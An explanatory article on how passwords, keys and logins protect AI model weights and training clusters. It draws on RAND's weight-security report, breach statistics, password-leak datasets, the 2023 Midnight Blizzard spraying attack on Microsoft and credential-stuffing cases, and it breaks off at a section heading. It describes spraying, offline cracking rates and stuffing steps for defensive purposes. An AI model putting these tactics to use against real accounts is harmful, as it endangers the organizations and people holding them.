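# Passwords, keys and logins that protect AI model weights and training systems

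## How logins and keys guard model weights and training clusters

Companies that build large AI models control access to them much as a bank or a web shop does, with credentials and systems that check them. A credential is a proof of identity, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Programs hold many more credentials than people do. At an AI developer, credentials protect two unusually valuable assets, the model's weights and the training cluster, which is the large group of linked computers that produces those weights.

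### What weights are and where copies exist

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, fill terabytes of storage. RAND, an American non-profit research organization, singled out weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they bring together everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

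A thief pays none of these costs. According to RAND, running a stolen model takes only two things besides the weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. Computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at 2024 prices, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The thief can run it on any large enough set of machines and pass it to others who can do the same. Cancelling the login that let the thief in does nothing to the file. The developer also cannot monitor how the copy is used or stop misuse by closing accounts, because those controls belong to the service around the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes an AI model, which is the trained network with its architecture and weights, from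 an AI system, which results from building the model into something larger. Someone who steals weights gets the model without the system. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two"; the press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

Copies exist in more places than an outsider might guess. RAND considered five environments:

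- training, where the weights come into being;
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune and study large models that have already been through training;
- internal deployment, for the company's own use;
- the public API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers' software sends requests to the model;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently.

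Each system that holds a copy of the weights has its own users, software and credentials. RAND warns that one additional, less secure copy is enough for a thief to steal the weights, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

Logins and keys suit model weights better than most secrets. Terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of text, and most people who use a model never need permission to read the weight file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models and finds these harder to protect. A developer can centralize weights on secured servers, but know-how spreads through code, documents and conversations, and passwords can't protect what researchers remember.

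### One ordinary day of access

Suppose an engineer wants to start a training job. She signs in through single sign-on, a central login service that confirms her identity to all the company's other applications. Authentication is the check on who or what is asking for access, and multifactor authentication requires two or more kinds of proof. In her case, she enters a password and then confirms the login with a device. Single sign-on lets the company protect one login well instead of relying on many weak ones, but anyone who gets in as this engineer can reach every application she can.

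After a user logs in, the login service issues a session token so that she doesn't have to log in again each time she clicks on something. The token is a string of characters that her browser sends with every later request, and it stands in for the whole login, including the second factor. If someone copies the token while it is still valid, the server will usually treat that person as her, however strong her password is.

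Next she opens the software that assigns work on the cluster. It already has her identity, so it now checks her authorization, which is what an authenticated person or program may do. Her team might be allowed to launch jobs on one project but not to read the finished weights of the company's best model. Such limits follow the principle of least privilege, under which each identity gets only the access its task needs. This restricts what somebody else could do with her account.

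A training job that runs for weeks cannot stop and wait for someone to approve a login on a phone, so it works under a machine identity, the identity under which a program, build job, server or AI agent authenticates. The job uses its own keys to read training data from storage and to write occasional checkpoints, which are saved copies of the current weights. Checkpoints limit the loss from a crash to hours of work instead of the whole run. After a crash, the job has to load the latest checkpoint, so its keys must usually permit reading the weights as well as writing them.

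Many of these keys are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A program can't prove its identity with a fingerprint or a phone as a person can, so unless the developer ties the key to particular machines, a stolen copy works from any computer. One remedy is to use short-lived credentials, which expire within minutes or hours, so a stolen copy soon stops working. A long-lived key in a forgotten settings file can keep working for years. Logs are of limited help in detecting theft because they record which identity made a request, and a thief's requests appear under the rightful owner's name. Requests at unusual times, from unusual places or for unusual amounts of data may still reveal the thief.

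In the evening the engineer signs out and her session ends. The job's keys go on working all night.

### Using a model, copying it, altering it

How much harm a stolen credential does depends on what it opens, and news reports of "access" to an AI model often blur this.

A customer's API key, or a staff account with permission to send prompts, lets its holder use the model. Unauthorized use can be serious, particularly if the model is unreleased or has dangerous skills, but the developer keeps the weights and can end the access by cancelling the key or account. Someone with permission to read the storage that holds the weights can copy them, and cancelling that person's access afterward does not remove the copy.

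An intruder with write access to training data, training code or checkpoints can alter the model. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* describes how altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, at the extreme, dangerous. A developer that notices in time can go back to a clean checkpoint, but the tampering is hard to notice because no file is missing and the model may behave normally in most respects.

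These categories overlap a little. The training job's keys in the example above would allow both copying and altering. Heavy use can also become a kind of copying through distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first model's answers. In an example from RAND, an intruder with an employee's credentials might reset the counters that limit how much a customer can query the API, and so collect enough answers to distil the model.

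RAND limited its report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledged that misuse of legitimate APIs and attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoned training data, also matter, but left them out. Its scores therefore apply to copying and are of little use for judging the danger of someone quietly using or altering a model.

### RAND's attack vectors

Within that scope RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

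- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The list includes an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public.

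One of the four vectors under "Compromising existing credentials" is social engineering, in which an attacker persuades or tricks an employee into helping. RAND cites a 2022 attack on the ride-hailing company Uber, in which the attacker used only targeted phishing and also talked his way past an authentication app. Another vector is password brute-forcing and cracking, in which the attacker tries default passwords, common passwords from old leaks, or variations on a person's own details. A worm that guessed passwords played a part in the 2014 attack on Sony. A third is exploitation of exposed credentials, in which the attacker uses a credential that somebody left in public code or on a badly configured server, as happened to the security-camera company Verkada in 2021.

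Expanding illegitimate access means using one foothold to obtain further credentials. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The attacker then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. The experts also worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people in operations or legal departments emergency access to, for example, all the relevant encryption keys. These accounts bypass most other defences, and their holders may not be especially good with computers.

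Real attacks combine these methods with each other and with methods from other categories. The LastPass case began with unauthorized code. In the SolarWinds breach, the attackers forged Microsoft cloud login tokens. RAND classifies this as undermining the access control system, although the result is much the same as with a stolen credential, since the system accepts a token it should have refused.

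### How RAND scored them

RAND estimated how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. These are the scores for the credential vectors.

| Attacker class | Size of operation | Social engineering | Password guessing | Exposed credentials | Expanding access |
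|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
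| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Credentials stand out most as a target for amateurs. Exposed credentials are one of only three vectors, out of 38, that reach a score of 3 for these attackers. The other two are attacks on unpatched software and social engineering. Password guessing scores lowest of the four credential vectors for every attacker class from OC2 upwards.

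These numbers are easy to overinterpret. They are for an average technology company with only commonplace security measures, and a frontier AI developer is hopefully better protected. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if much remains to be done. Each score is for a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the class, so repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Ten independent attempts at 30 percent each would have about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on one company are hardly independent, though, because a defence that stops the first will probably stop the others.

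The scores are expert judgements, not measured frequencies. RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methodology chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion, and 14 of them worked at frontier AI companies. They gave estimates, commented on drafts and debated them in workshops, although most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. Each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of their opinions, after RAND removed any claim of infeasibility that known cases contradicted. The experts largely agreed on digital attacks, including those on credentials, which is somewhat reassuring, but people who read the same incident reports may also share the same mistakes. RAND thought it plausible that the assessments were too low, because many attacks never become public, and it marked social engineering and password guessing as vectors whose nature could change very rapidly.

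### How often break-ins start from a credential

Counts of such breaches have to come from data that isn't specific to AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from about autumn 2024 to autumn 2025. The anonymized cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The figures on how attackers first got in exclude errors and misuse, which leaves 19,905 breaches. Of these, 13 percent began with credential abuse and 31 percent with the exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

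Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credentials had ranked first in every earlier edition of the report, which is now in its 19th. Part of the fall comes from a change in counting. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon now counts pretexting separately, which means winning someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. Pretexting accounted for 6 percent of break-ins and phishing for another 16 percent, and attackers often use both to get logins. The 13 percent is therefore best read as the share of break-ins in which the attacker already had a working credential at the start.

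The victims include factories, hospitals, banks and schools, so their figures apply to an AI developer only by analogy. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, uses the same data and reports that 39 percent of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage. For weight theft, this figure is probably more relevant than the one for initial access, because an intruder who enters through a software flaw seldom has direct access to the weights and will often still need an identity with permission to read them.

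## Guessed passwords: a billion leaked passwords and the break-in at Microsoft in 2023

Guessing is often the easiest way to get a working credential, since it requires no software flaw or help from an employee. In online guessing, the attacker submits guesses to the real login service, which checks each one and can block further attempts. In offline guessing, the attacker has already stolen a copy of the service's password records and tests guesses against it on computers where nobody can interfere. Offline guessing is much faster, so a password that withstands online guessing may still be guessed offline.

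### Online guessing and spraying

Most login services lock an account, or slow down further attempts, after a few wrong passwords in a row, so it is pointless to try thousands of passwords on one employee's account. Attackers have adapted with password spraying, in which they try a few very common passwords on many accounts. Because the lockout counts failures per account, no single account collects enough of them to lock.

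Spraying works only if some account holders have picked the passwords that attackers try first. RAND cites figures showing that 6 percent of passwords are among the 1,000 most common, and 54 percent are among the 10 million most common. Both figures come from a dataset that Ata Hakçıl put online in the summer of 2020. Dazeinfo's *Do you know why hackers quickly gain access to your system* (2020) describes him as a Turkish student of computer science and engineering at a university in Cyprus.

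Hakçıl used dumps, which are files of usernames and passwords that thieves had taken from many services and others had passed around. Krasnogolovy explains in *The researcher found that every 142nd password is “123456”* that such dumps had been piling up for more than a decade on code-sharing sites, hacker forums and file-sharing services. According to *Pwdb Public*, a copy of the dataset with its description, Hakçıl started from over a billion lines and filtered out 257,669,588 as gibberish or test accounts. He counted 168,919,919 different passwords and 393,386,953 different usernames. The most common password, "123456", made up 0.722 percent of the total, or about one in 140. The top 1,000 made up 6.607 percent, which is close to RAND's 6 percent.

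The other figure is less certain. RAND says the 10 million most common passwords account for 54 percent of the total, but this copy of the description says 36.28 percent. The difference probably doesn't matter much to a defender, because under either figure an attacker could guess more than a third of the passwords with a list that fits on a memory stick.

There are other reasons for caution. Of the 1,000 most common passwords, 37 were missing from RockYou, an older list of 14 million passwords that security testers routinely use, and Hakçıl suspected that about eight of those 37 came from test accounts or bad dumps. One is a placeholder that software had written in place of a password. Hakçıl planned to keep adding dumps in batches of a billion, but Ecosyste.ms' *ignis-sec/Pwdb-Public*, a catalogue entry for the original, lists its creation date as 24 June 2020 and its last change as 1 July.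 The figures therefore describe leaks from before mid-2020.

Counting lines in dumps also overstates the number of people in them. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether a leak included their details. In *That 16 billion password story aka data troll*, he describes a collection of 2.7 billion rows that shrank to 325 million distinct records and then to 109 million email addresses. If an account appears in several of Hakçıl's dumps, its password may be counted several times.

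The top of the list, at least, has barely changed. Comparitech's *The most-used passwords of 2025* found "123456" 7.6 million times in that year's leaks. According to the University of South Alabama's *Don't use these passwords*, a separate count by the security firm Digital Shadows put the most common password's share at 0.46 percent, which is lower than Hakçıl's figure but of the same order of magnitude.

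### Do employees choose passwords like these?

Work passwords are probably not quite like these leaked ones. Much of what leaks comes from shops, games and forums, where people may not care what happens to the account. An employer can refuse "123456", and staff at a company with single sign-on have to remember one password instead of many. The sample also leans towards weak passwords because, when a service stored its passwords in scrambled form, a readable list can include only those that somebody has managed to unscramble, which leaves out the strong ones.

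But a company has other accounts besides those of its careful employees, such as test accounts, accounts for old projects, and accounts that a contractor set up in a hurry. Nobody logs in to these often enough to notice how bad the password is, so their passwords may be even weaker than the consumer figures indicate.

### What this means for 400 accounts

If a company had 400 accounts with passwords like those in the dataset, an attacker who could make 1,000 guesses at each account would guess 400 × 0.06 = 24 passwords on average. This would take up to 400,000 login attempts, which lockouts are meant to prevent. An attacker who risked only one guess per account per day would need almost three years.

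If the attacker gets only one guess at each account and uses "123456" every time, the expected number of successes is 400 × 0.00722, or about 2.9. That is about a ninth of what all thousand guesses would yield, because the popularity of passwords falls off steeply. This makes spraying attractive, but it also means that defenders can prevent many successful guesses with little effort by banning a short list of the most common passwords.

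An attacker may need only one account to get in. If 0.722 percent of people use "123456", as in Hakçıl's data, the chance that it opens at least one of 400 accounts is 1 − (1 − 0.00722)⁴⁰⁰, or about 94 percent. With the Digital Shadows share of 0.46 percent, the chance is 84 percent. If the company's staff are ten times less likely than Hakçıl's users to pick "123456", it drops to about 25 percent, which is still worrying for an attack that takes so little effort.

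These last percentages are correct only if passwords are independent, meaning that knowing one person's password doesn't help you guess a colleague's. The expected numbers (24 and 2.9) require only that each account has the stated chance of a match. In a real company, passwords depend on each other a good deal. A rule that bans "123456" removes it from all 400 accounts at once, so that guess can't work. If a help desk gives every newcomer the same starting password, one lucky guess may open dozens of accounts.

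### Offline guessing against a stolen file

A well-run service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that turns any input into a string of fixed length and that nobody knows how to run backwards. When a user logs in, the service hashes the password they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file of hashes can't read the passwords from it, but can hash one guess after another and look for a match, with no lockout to limit the number of guesses.

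Two additions make this harder. A salt is a random value that the service generates for each account, mixes into the password before hashing and stores next to the hash. Without salts, two people with the same password have the same hash, so a thief can hash a guess once and check it against the whole file, or prepare huge tables of hashes in advance. Salts force the thief to start again for every account. They don't protect a single account that the thief is targeting, because the stolen file contains the salt too.

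The other addition is a deliberately slow hash, a function that needs many rounds of calculation or a lot of memory. A user does not notice if her login takes a tenth of a second longer, but a thief has to repeat the slow calculation for every guess.

How much this helps depends on how unpredictable the password is, which is measured by its entropy in bits. If a program picks a password at random from N equally likely ones, the entropy is log₂ N. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed to try them all. An ordinary keyboard has 95 printable characters, so a random eight-character password has 95⁸ possibilities, or 52.6 bits of entropy.

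This table gives the time to try every possibility against one account. On average the thief succeeds halfway through.

| Password | Possibilities | Fast hash, 10¹¹ guesses a second | Slow hash, 10⁵ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 10 million most common | 10⁷ | 0.0001 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Eight random printable characters | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 18 hours | 2,100 years |
| 60 random bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 133 days | 365,000 years |
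| Twelve random printable characters | 5.4 × 10²³ | 171,000 years | 171 billion years |

Attackers without a state agency's resources can make 10¹¹ guesses a second. *How viable is password cracking in digital forensic investigation* (2021), a presentation on what police can expect to crack, puts the speed of a single 600-euro graphics card at 54 billion guesses a second, so two would be enough. According to the presentation, one such card would take two days to crack an eight-character password. Hardware has improved since, and thieves can rent it.

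People don't choose passwords at random, so a sensible attacker tries the most popular ones first, then words with a digit or a year at the end. The average password in Hakçıl's data has 9.48 characters. A password of nine random characters would last about 73 days at the fast rate, but a third to a half of the passwords in the data are on the list in the first row of the table, which the attacker gets through in a tenth of a millisecond.

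The rest are also weaker than their length suggests. Only 12 percent of the passwords contain a special character, 26 percent consist entirely of lowercase letters, and 13 percent are all digits. At the fast rate, a password of nine lowercase letters lasts 54 seconds, even if the letters are random. Rare passwords are hardly better. Of those that Hakçıl found only once, just 7 percent contain a special character, so a program that tries letters and digits would still guess many of them.

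A slow hash therefore protects random passwords much better than popular ones. A thief who stole the file for the 400 accounts, each with its own salt and a slow hash, would need 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, to try all 10 million common passwords on every account. This would recover between 145 and 216 passwords if the staff chose theirs as Hakçıl's users did.

Software keys are usually safe from guessing, because a program generates them and can make them any length. A random 128-bit key is too long to guess, online or offline, so an attacker has to find or steal a copy. The same is true of a person's long random password, but its length and randomness no longer protect it if the owner reuses it on another site and either site leaks it.

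### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into the company's systems by password spraying. The American and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Other security firms call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, at least six weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later.

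Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the attackers guessed passwords. They tried only a few passwords on each of a limited number of accounts, to avoid triggering lockouts and alarms. They routed the attempts through home internet connections in many places, so the traffic came from addresses that ordinary customers also use and that changed too fast for a blocklist. Each round of so few guesses must have been unlikely to succeed, but the attackers could keep going until one did.

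The attackers guessed the password of an old test account that did not have multifactor authentication. The account belonged to a non-production test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and applications. Microsoft did not publish the password or say how many accounts the attackers tried.

So far the attackers had access only to a test environment, which should have been of little use to them. But the tenant also contained an old test application that used OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator give an application access to data without handing over a password. This application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, and the attackers took it over. They then created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment. Finally, they used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows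 access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

From then on, the attackers no longer needed the guessed password, because their applications logged in to the email service under machine identities. Microsoft points out that an attacker who controls such applications can keep access even after losing the original account. Resetting the test account's password would have left the applications in place.

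In its first disclosure, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the group had read "a very small percentage" of corporate email accounts and taken some messages and attachments. The accounts included those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. At first the attackers were looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. At that point, the company had no evidence that they had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

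In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained secrets, including some that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The group also increased its password spraying in February, in some respects to ten times January's already large volume. Microsoft had still found no sign that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems. It did not mention AI systems in the March update, so there is no public evidence that anyone accessed model weights.

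Ordinary security measures could have stopped this attack. A ban on common passwords might have blocked the password spray, depending on what the password was. Multifactor authentication on the test account would very probably have blocked it. Microsoft says its rules would now enforce multifactor authentication if the same team set up such a tenant.

Least privilege would have helped even more, because it would have limited what the attackers could do after guessing the password. If the old application's rights had been confined to its test tenant, the attackers would have needed another way into the corporate environment. Microsoft now advises customers to review the rights of every user and application identity, especially those no longer in use. If an application needs to read email, Microsoft recommends limiting its access to specific mailboxes. AI developers could apply the same advice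 to storage. An application left over from an abandoned experiment would be as dangerous as Microsoft's test application if it could still read every checkpoint, and multifactor authentication for staff would not fix that.

The attackers in this case used a forgotten way in. RAND describes a similar break-in at the software company Citrix, where attackers sprayed passwords through IMAP, an old protocol for fetching email. Companies tend to add strong authentication to the login page that everybody sees, but older interfaces may keep accepting a password alone for years.

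### How many intrusions still start this way

RAND also cited a 2023 finding by Google Cloud that weak passwords led to nearly half of the security incidents among its customers. The share was similar in the first half of 2025, for which Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes 47.1 percent of initial access to weak or absent credentials. In the second half of the year this fell to 27.2 percent, while the share for flaws in third-party software rose from 2.9 to 44.5 percent. Google Cloud noted in a post on the report that software flaws had overtaken weak or missing credentials for the first time since the series began in 2021.

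The smaller share of break-ins through weak credentials does not necessarily mean that there were fewer of them. Suppose there were 100 incidents in the first half of the year, 47 of them through credentials. If the number of credential incidents then stayed at 47 but made up only 27.2 percent of all incidents, the total must have risen to about 173. Attacks on software must have risen from 3 to 77, which accounts for practically the whole increase. Google suggests that its own stricter default settings may have blocked the easier ways in. That is possible, though as a cloud provider it has an interest in that explanation. Google did not give the underlying counts, and it warns that the data cover only a subset of the activity it observed.

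"Weak or absent" also includes cases that take no guessing. RAND mentions hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, that left control panels for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster, open to the internet without a password. Google counts leaked credentials separately. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* put them at 2.9 percent for the first half of 2025.

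The 2026 edition also reports that intruders got in through identity problems in 83 percent of incidents, which looks like a contradiction. This figure comes from cases that Google's Mandiant teams handled in the second half of 2025, across several cloud providers and online services, and the intruders mostly wanted data. Stolen credentials and compromised relationships with other companies each started 21 percent of these cases, phone calls that tricked people started 17 percent, and email phishing started 12 percent. Guessed passwords are not a separate category. These cases are probably the closer comparison for an AI developer, since a thief of weights is also after data. They suggest that guessing is now a minor route into organizations of this sort, but Midnight Blizzard's break-in at Microsoft is a good reason not to rule it out.

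### Has AI made guessing easier?

Language models are good at finding patterns in text, and human passwords are full of patterns, so the models can probably help guess them. PassGPT, a language model for guessing passwords, is an early example from before 2025. Its co-author Hitaj told SRI, an American research institute, that it guessed twice as many previously unseen passwords as any earlier model. This is a developer's claim, and it concerns the order in which a program makes its guesses. A better order finds human-chosen passwords sooner, mostly in offline guessing, where there is time to try a long list. It doesn't help with passwords from a proper random generator, because every order of guesses is equally good against them.

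AI can also weaken passwords when people ask a chatbot to invent them. Gizmodo's *AI generated passwords are apparently quite easy to crack* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, for 50 passwords. Every one started with a letter, usually a capital G, and the second character was nearly always a 7. Six characters, among them "L", "9" and "$", appeared in all 50, while most of the alphabet never appeared. Nearly all of ChatGPT's suggestions began with "v", and most of Gemini's began with an upper- or lowercase "K". These passwords look random, and a website's strength meter might well rate them as strong, but their entropy is far below what the table above assumes for their length. The random generator in a password manager is an easy way to avoid this problem.

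The 2026 evidence on actual attacks concerns stolen credentials. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarizes findings by Google's threat researchers. In one case, an attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents searched for vulnerable systems and took the credentials they found there. In another case, the researchers found a server that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. The network company Cloudflare (2026) likewise says that "the era of brute force entry is fading" as attackers turn to stolen session tokens, but it sells protection against such attacks and so is not a neutral observer.

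None of this is good evidence that password guessing has changed as quickly as RAND thought it might. Even with a capable model, an online attacker can only make a few guesses before being locked out, and an offline attacker still can't crack a random password. So far, attackers with AI agents seem to have gained more by collecting credentials that other people left exposed than by guessing passwords.

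## What people do with their passwords, and which password rules follow

An attacker doesn't need to guess a password if its owner has left it where others can read it, or has reused it on a site that later leaked. RAND cites figures on how common the first problem is among employees: 57 percent write passwords on sticky notes, 49 percent save them in plaintext documents, and 62 percent share them by text message or email. The figures come from Keeper Security's *Workplace Password Malpractice Report* (2021). Keeper sells a password manager, a program that generates, stores and fills in passwords, and recommends it as the solution. The company therefore had a commercial reason to look for bad habits, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

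### What employees told Keeper

In February 2021, Keeper and the survey firm Pollfish questioned 1,000 full-time employees in the United States who used passwords to log in to online accounts for work. If the 1,000 were a random sample, chance alone could shift a figure like 57 percent by about three points in either direction. A "yes" is harder to interpret, because the 37 percent who said they had used their employer's name in a work password may have done so once, years earlier.

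RAND's second figure doesn't quite match the report. According to Keeper Security, 49 percent of respondents save work passwords "in a document in the cloud", which may well require its own login. The summary at the top of Keeper Security's *Workplace Password Habits Leave Organizations Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, a web page about the same survey, calls these "unprotected, plain-text documents", and RAND's wording is similar. Respondents could evidently give several answers, since 51 percent said they kept passwords in a document on their computer and 55 percent on their phone.

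Some of the percentages describe only part of the sample. Keeper reports that 67 percent had lost their sticky notes, but only 57 percent wrote any, so the 67 percent must refer to the note writers. About 38 percent of everyone surveyed had therefore lost their notes.

These habits are not equally dangerous. A visitor can read a sticky note in somebody's kitchen, but an attacker in another country can't. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's login guidelines, used to define a password as a secret that the user memorizes. In the 2025 edition of those guidelines, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* says that the user may memorize or record it.

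Sending a password by text or email is worse, because a copy stays in both the sender's and the recipient's accounts until someone deletes it. The group that broke into Microsoft in 2023 found secrets in the emails it stole and used them to gain further access.

Sharing passwords was also common. In the survey, 46 percent said their company shares passwords for accounts used by several people, and 34 percent had shared a work password with colleagues on their team. If five people use one login, the logs can't show which of them copied a file. Thirty-two percent of respondents had logged in to an account that belonged to a previous employer. Those employers apparently hadn't closed the accounts or changed shared passwords when people left.

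In the same survey, 44 percent of respondents said they used the same passwords for personal and work accounts. Attackers can exploit this reuse from anywhere.

### How much reuse researchers have measured

Survey answers depend on memory and candour, so it helps to compare them with records of the passwords people use. *A Large-Scale Study of Web Password Habits* (Florêncio and Herley, 2007) recorded password use on the computers of half a million people over three months. The average user had about 25 accounts but only six or seven passwords, according to a summary in *Tangled Web of Password Reuse* (Das, Bonneau and colleagues, 2014). Each password therefore protected about four accounts on average.

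Later studies of this kind were much smaller. *Observing Passwords in Their Natural Habitat* describes a project that has monitored the home Windows computers of about 500 participants since 2014. It also cites a study that captured the real passwords of 134 people over six weeks and found high levels of reuse.

Other researchers have looked for email addresses that appear in leaks from two sites and checked whether the passwords match. This method can easily give misleading results, as an early example shows. *Actual password reuse between two breached web sites with hashed passwords* summarizes a 2011 analysis of 456 email addresses that appeared in leaks from both Gawker and Rootkit.com. The analyst could crack both passwords for 161 of these users, and 76 percent of those 161 had used exactly the same password on both sites.

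But people whose passwords are easy to crack are not typical. For another 123 users, the analyst had cracked the password from only one site. These users can't have used the same password on both, because cracking one would have revealed the other. After allowing for them, the analyst estimated that 49 percent of users had the same or a similar password on the two sites.

Das and colleagues studied several hundred thousand leaked passwords from eleven websites and estimated that 42 to 51 percent of users reuse a password across sites.

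In the largest of these comparisons, *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service*, Wang, Jan and colleagues (2017) collected 107 sets of passwords that had leaked between 2008 and 2016. The sets contained readable passwords from at least two services for 28.8 million people, 38 percent of whom had used the same password on two services.

The researchers also compared every possible pair of passwords belonging to the same person, which gives defenders a more useful number. Of the 37.3 million pairs, 34.3 percent were identical. An attacker who knew someone's password for one of these services therefore had about a one-in-three chance of getting into another with it.

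The 38 percent figure probably underestimates how many people ever reuse a password. For 88 percent of the people in the data, the leaks contained only two passwords. Someone with 25 accounts could use one password for ten of them and still show up with two different ones. Among people with three leaked passwords, 63 percent had at least two that were identical, and among those with four, 79 percent did. The share falls again for people with more than four, who are few and who more often modify an old password. Having so few leaked passwords per person may explain why people admit to more reuse than the leaks show. Wang and colleagues compare their 38 percent with a self-reported 51 percent from Das and colleagues.

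The data are also biased in the other direction. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks that contained only salted hashes, because these are hard to crack at scale. The remaining leaks came from services that had protected their passwords badly, and users of many of these services may not have cared much about their accounts. About 60 percent of the passwords came from social networks such as Myspace. All the passwords are now at least ten years old, and habits may have changed since.

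Passwords for email accounts matched another password of the same person in 60.4 percent of pairs. Reusing an email password is especially worrying because whoever controls an email account can often reset the passwords of other accounts. But I would be cautious with this figure, because if thieves compiled some of the email lists by trying passwords leaked elsewhere, those lists would contain far too many reused passwords.

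People with institutional email addresses reused passwords much like everyone else. The data included 128,036 users with addresses at educational institutions, 7,376 with military addresses and 3,384 with US government ones. In each group, about 30 percent of the password pairs were identical. These passwords were for outside services, so they do not show what the same people used to log in at work.

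### How credential stuffing works

Credential stuffing is an attack that relies on reuse. It goes roughly like this:

1. A thief copies the user records of a badly protected service and recovers as many passwords as possible from the hashes.
2. The records circulate, and an attacker compiles a list of email addresses with their passwords.
3. The attacker's software tries each address and password once on a different service.
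4. Wherever the owner has reused the password, the service accepts the login at the first attempt.

A lockout doesn't help, because no account receives a series of wrong guesses. A long, random password doesn't help either if the attacker already has it.

If an attacker found leaked passwords for 100 employees of the previous section's 400-account company, and about a third of them used the same password at work, 100 login attempts would open about 34 accounts. Trying "123456" on all 400 accounts would open about three. Even if these employees were ten times less likely to reuse a password, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one of the 100 leaked passwords worked, assuming the employees chose their passwords independently of each other.

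By 2010, attackers were already trying stolen logins on other sites on a large scale. In January of that year, Twitter made millions of users change their passwords after attackers tried logins stolen from a file-sharing site. The hacker who exposed 32 million logins from the gaming site RockYou claimed that at least 10 percent of them also worked on PayPal, though he may have exaggerated. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 press report that reused logins had put more than 20 million accounts at the Chinese retailer Alibaba at risk.

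### Dropbox in 2012

The most instructive case for an employer is the file-storage company Dropbox. One of its employees had used the same password for work and for LinkedIn, a networking site. After LinkedIn's passwords leaked, attackers used this one to get Dropbox customers' login details, according to RAND. A 2016 press report cited by Wang and colleagues puts the number of stolen customer logins at more than 60 million.

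The theft at one company thus led to a theft at another, which gave attackers a new list to try elsewhere. The extent of the leaks took years to become public. According to other press reports cited in the same paper, 117 million LinkedIn email addresses and passwords from the 2012 breach appeared online only in 2016, and stolen Dropbox passwords were also circulating that year. A company that waits for public news of a leak may respond several years late.

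Dropbox could not have prevented the breach at LinkedIn. Stricter rules on length or special characters would not have protected an employee who used the same strong password on both sites. A second factor would probably have stopped the attackers at the login page. Least privilege might have limited the damage, since few employees need access to all customers' stored logins.

A reused password can also expose information that helps with a later attack. Wang and colleagues mention a 2015 report that attackers got into the bug tracker of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, through reused passwords. Developers use a bug tracker to record flaws, including ones they haven't fixed yet.

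### Why small changes to an old password help little

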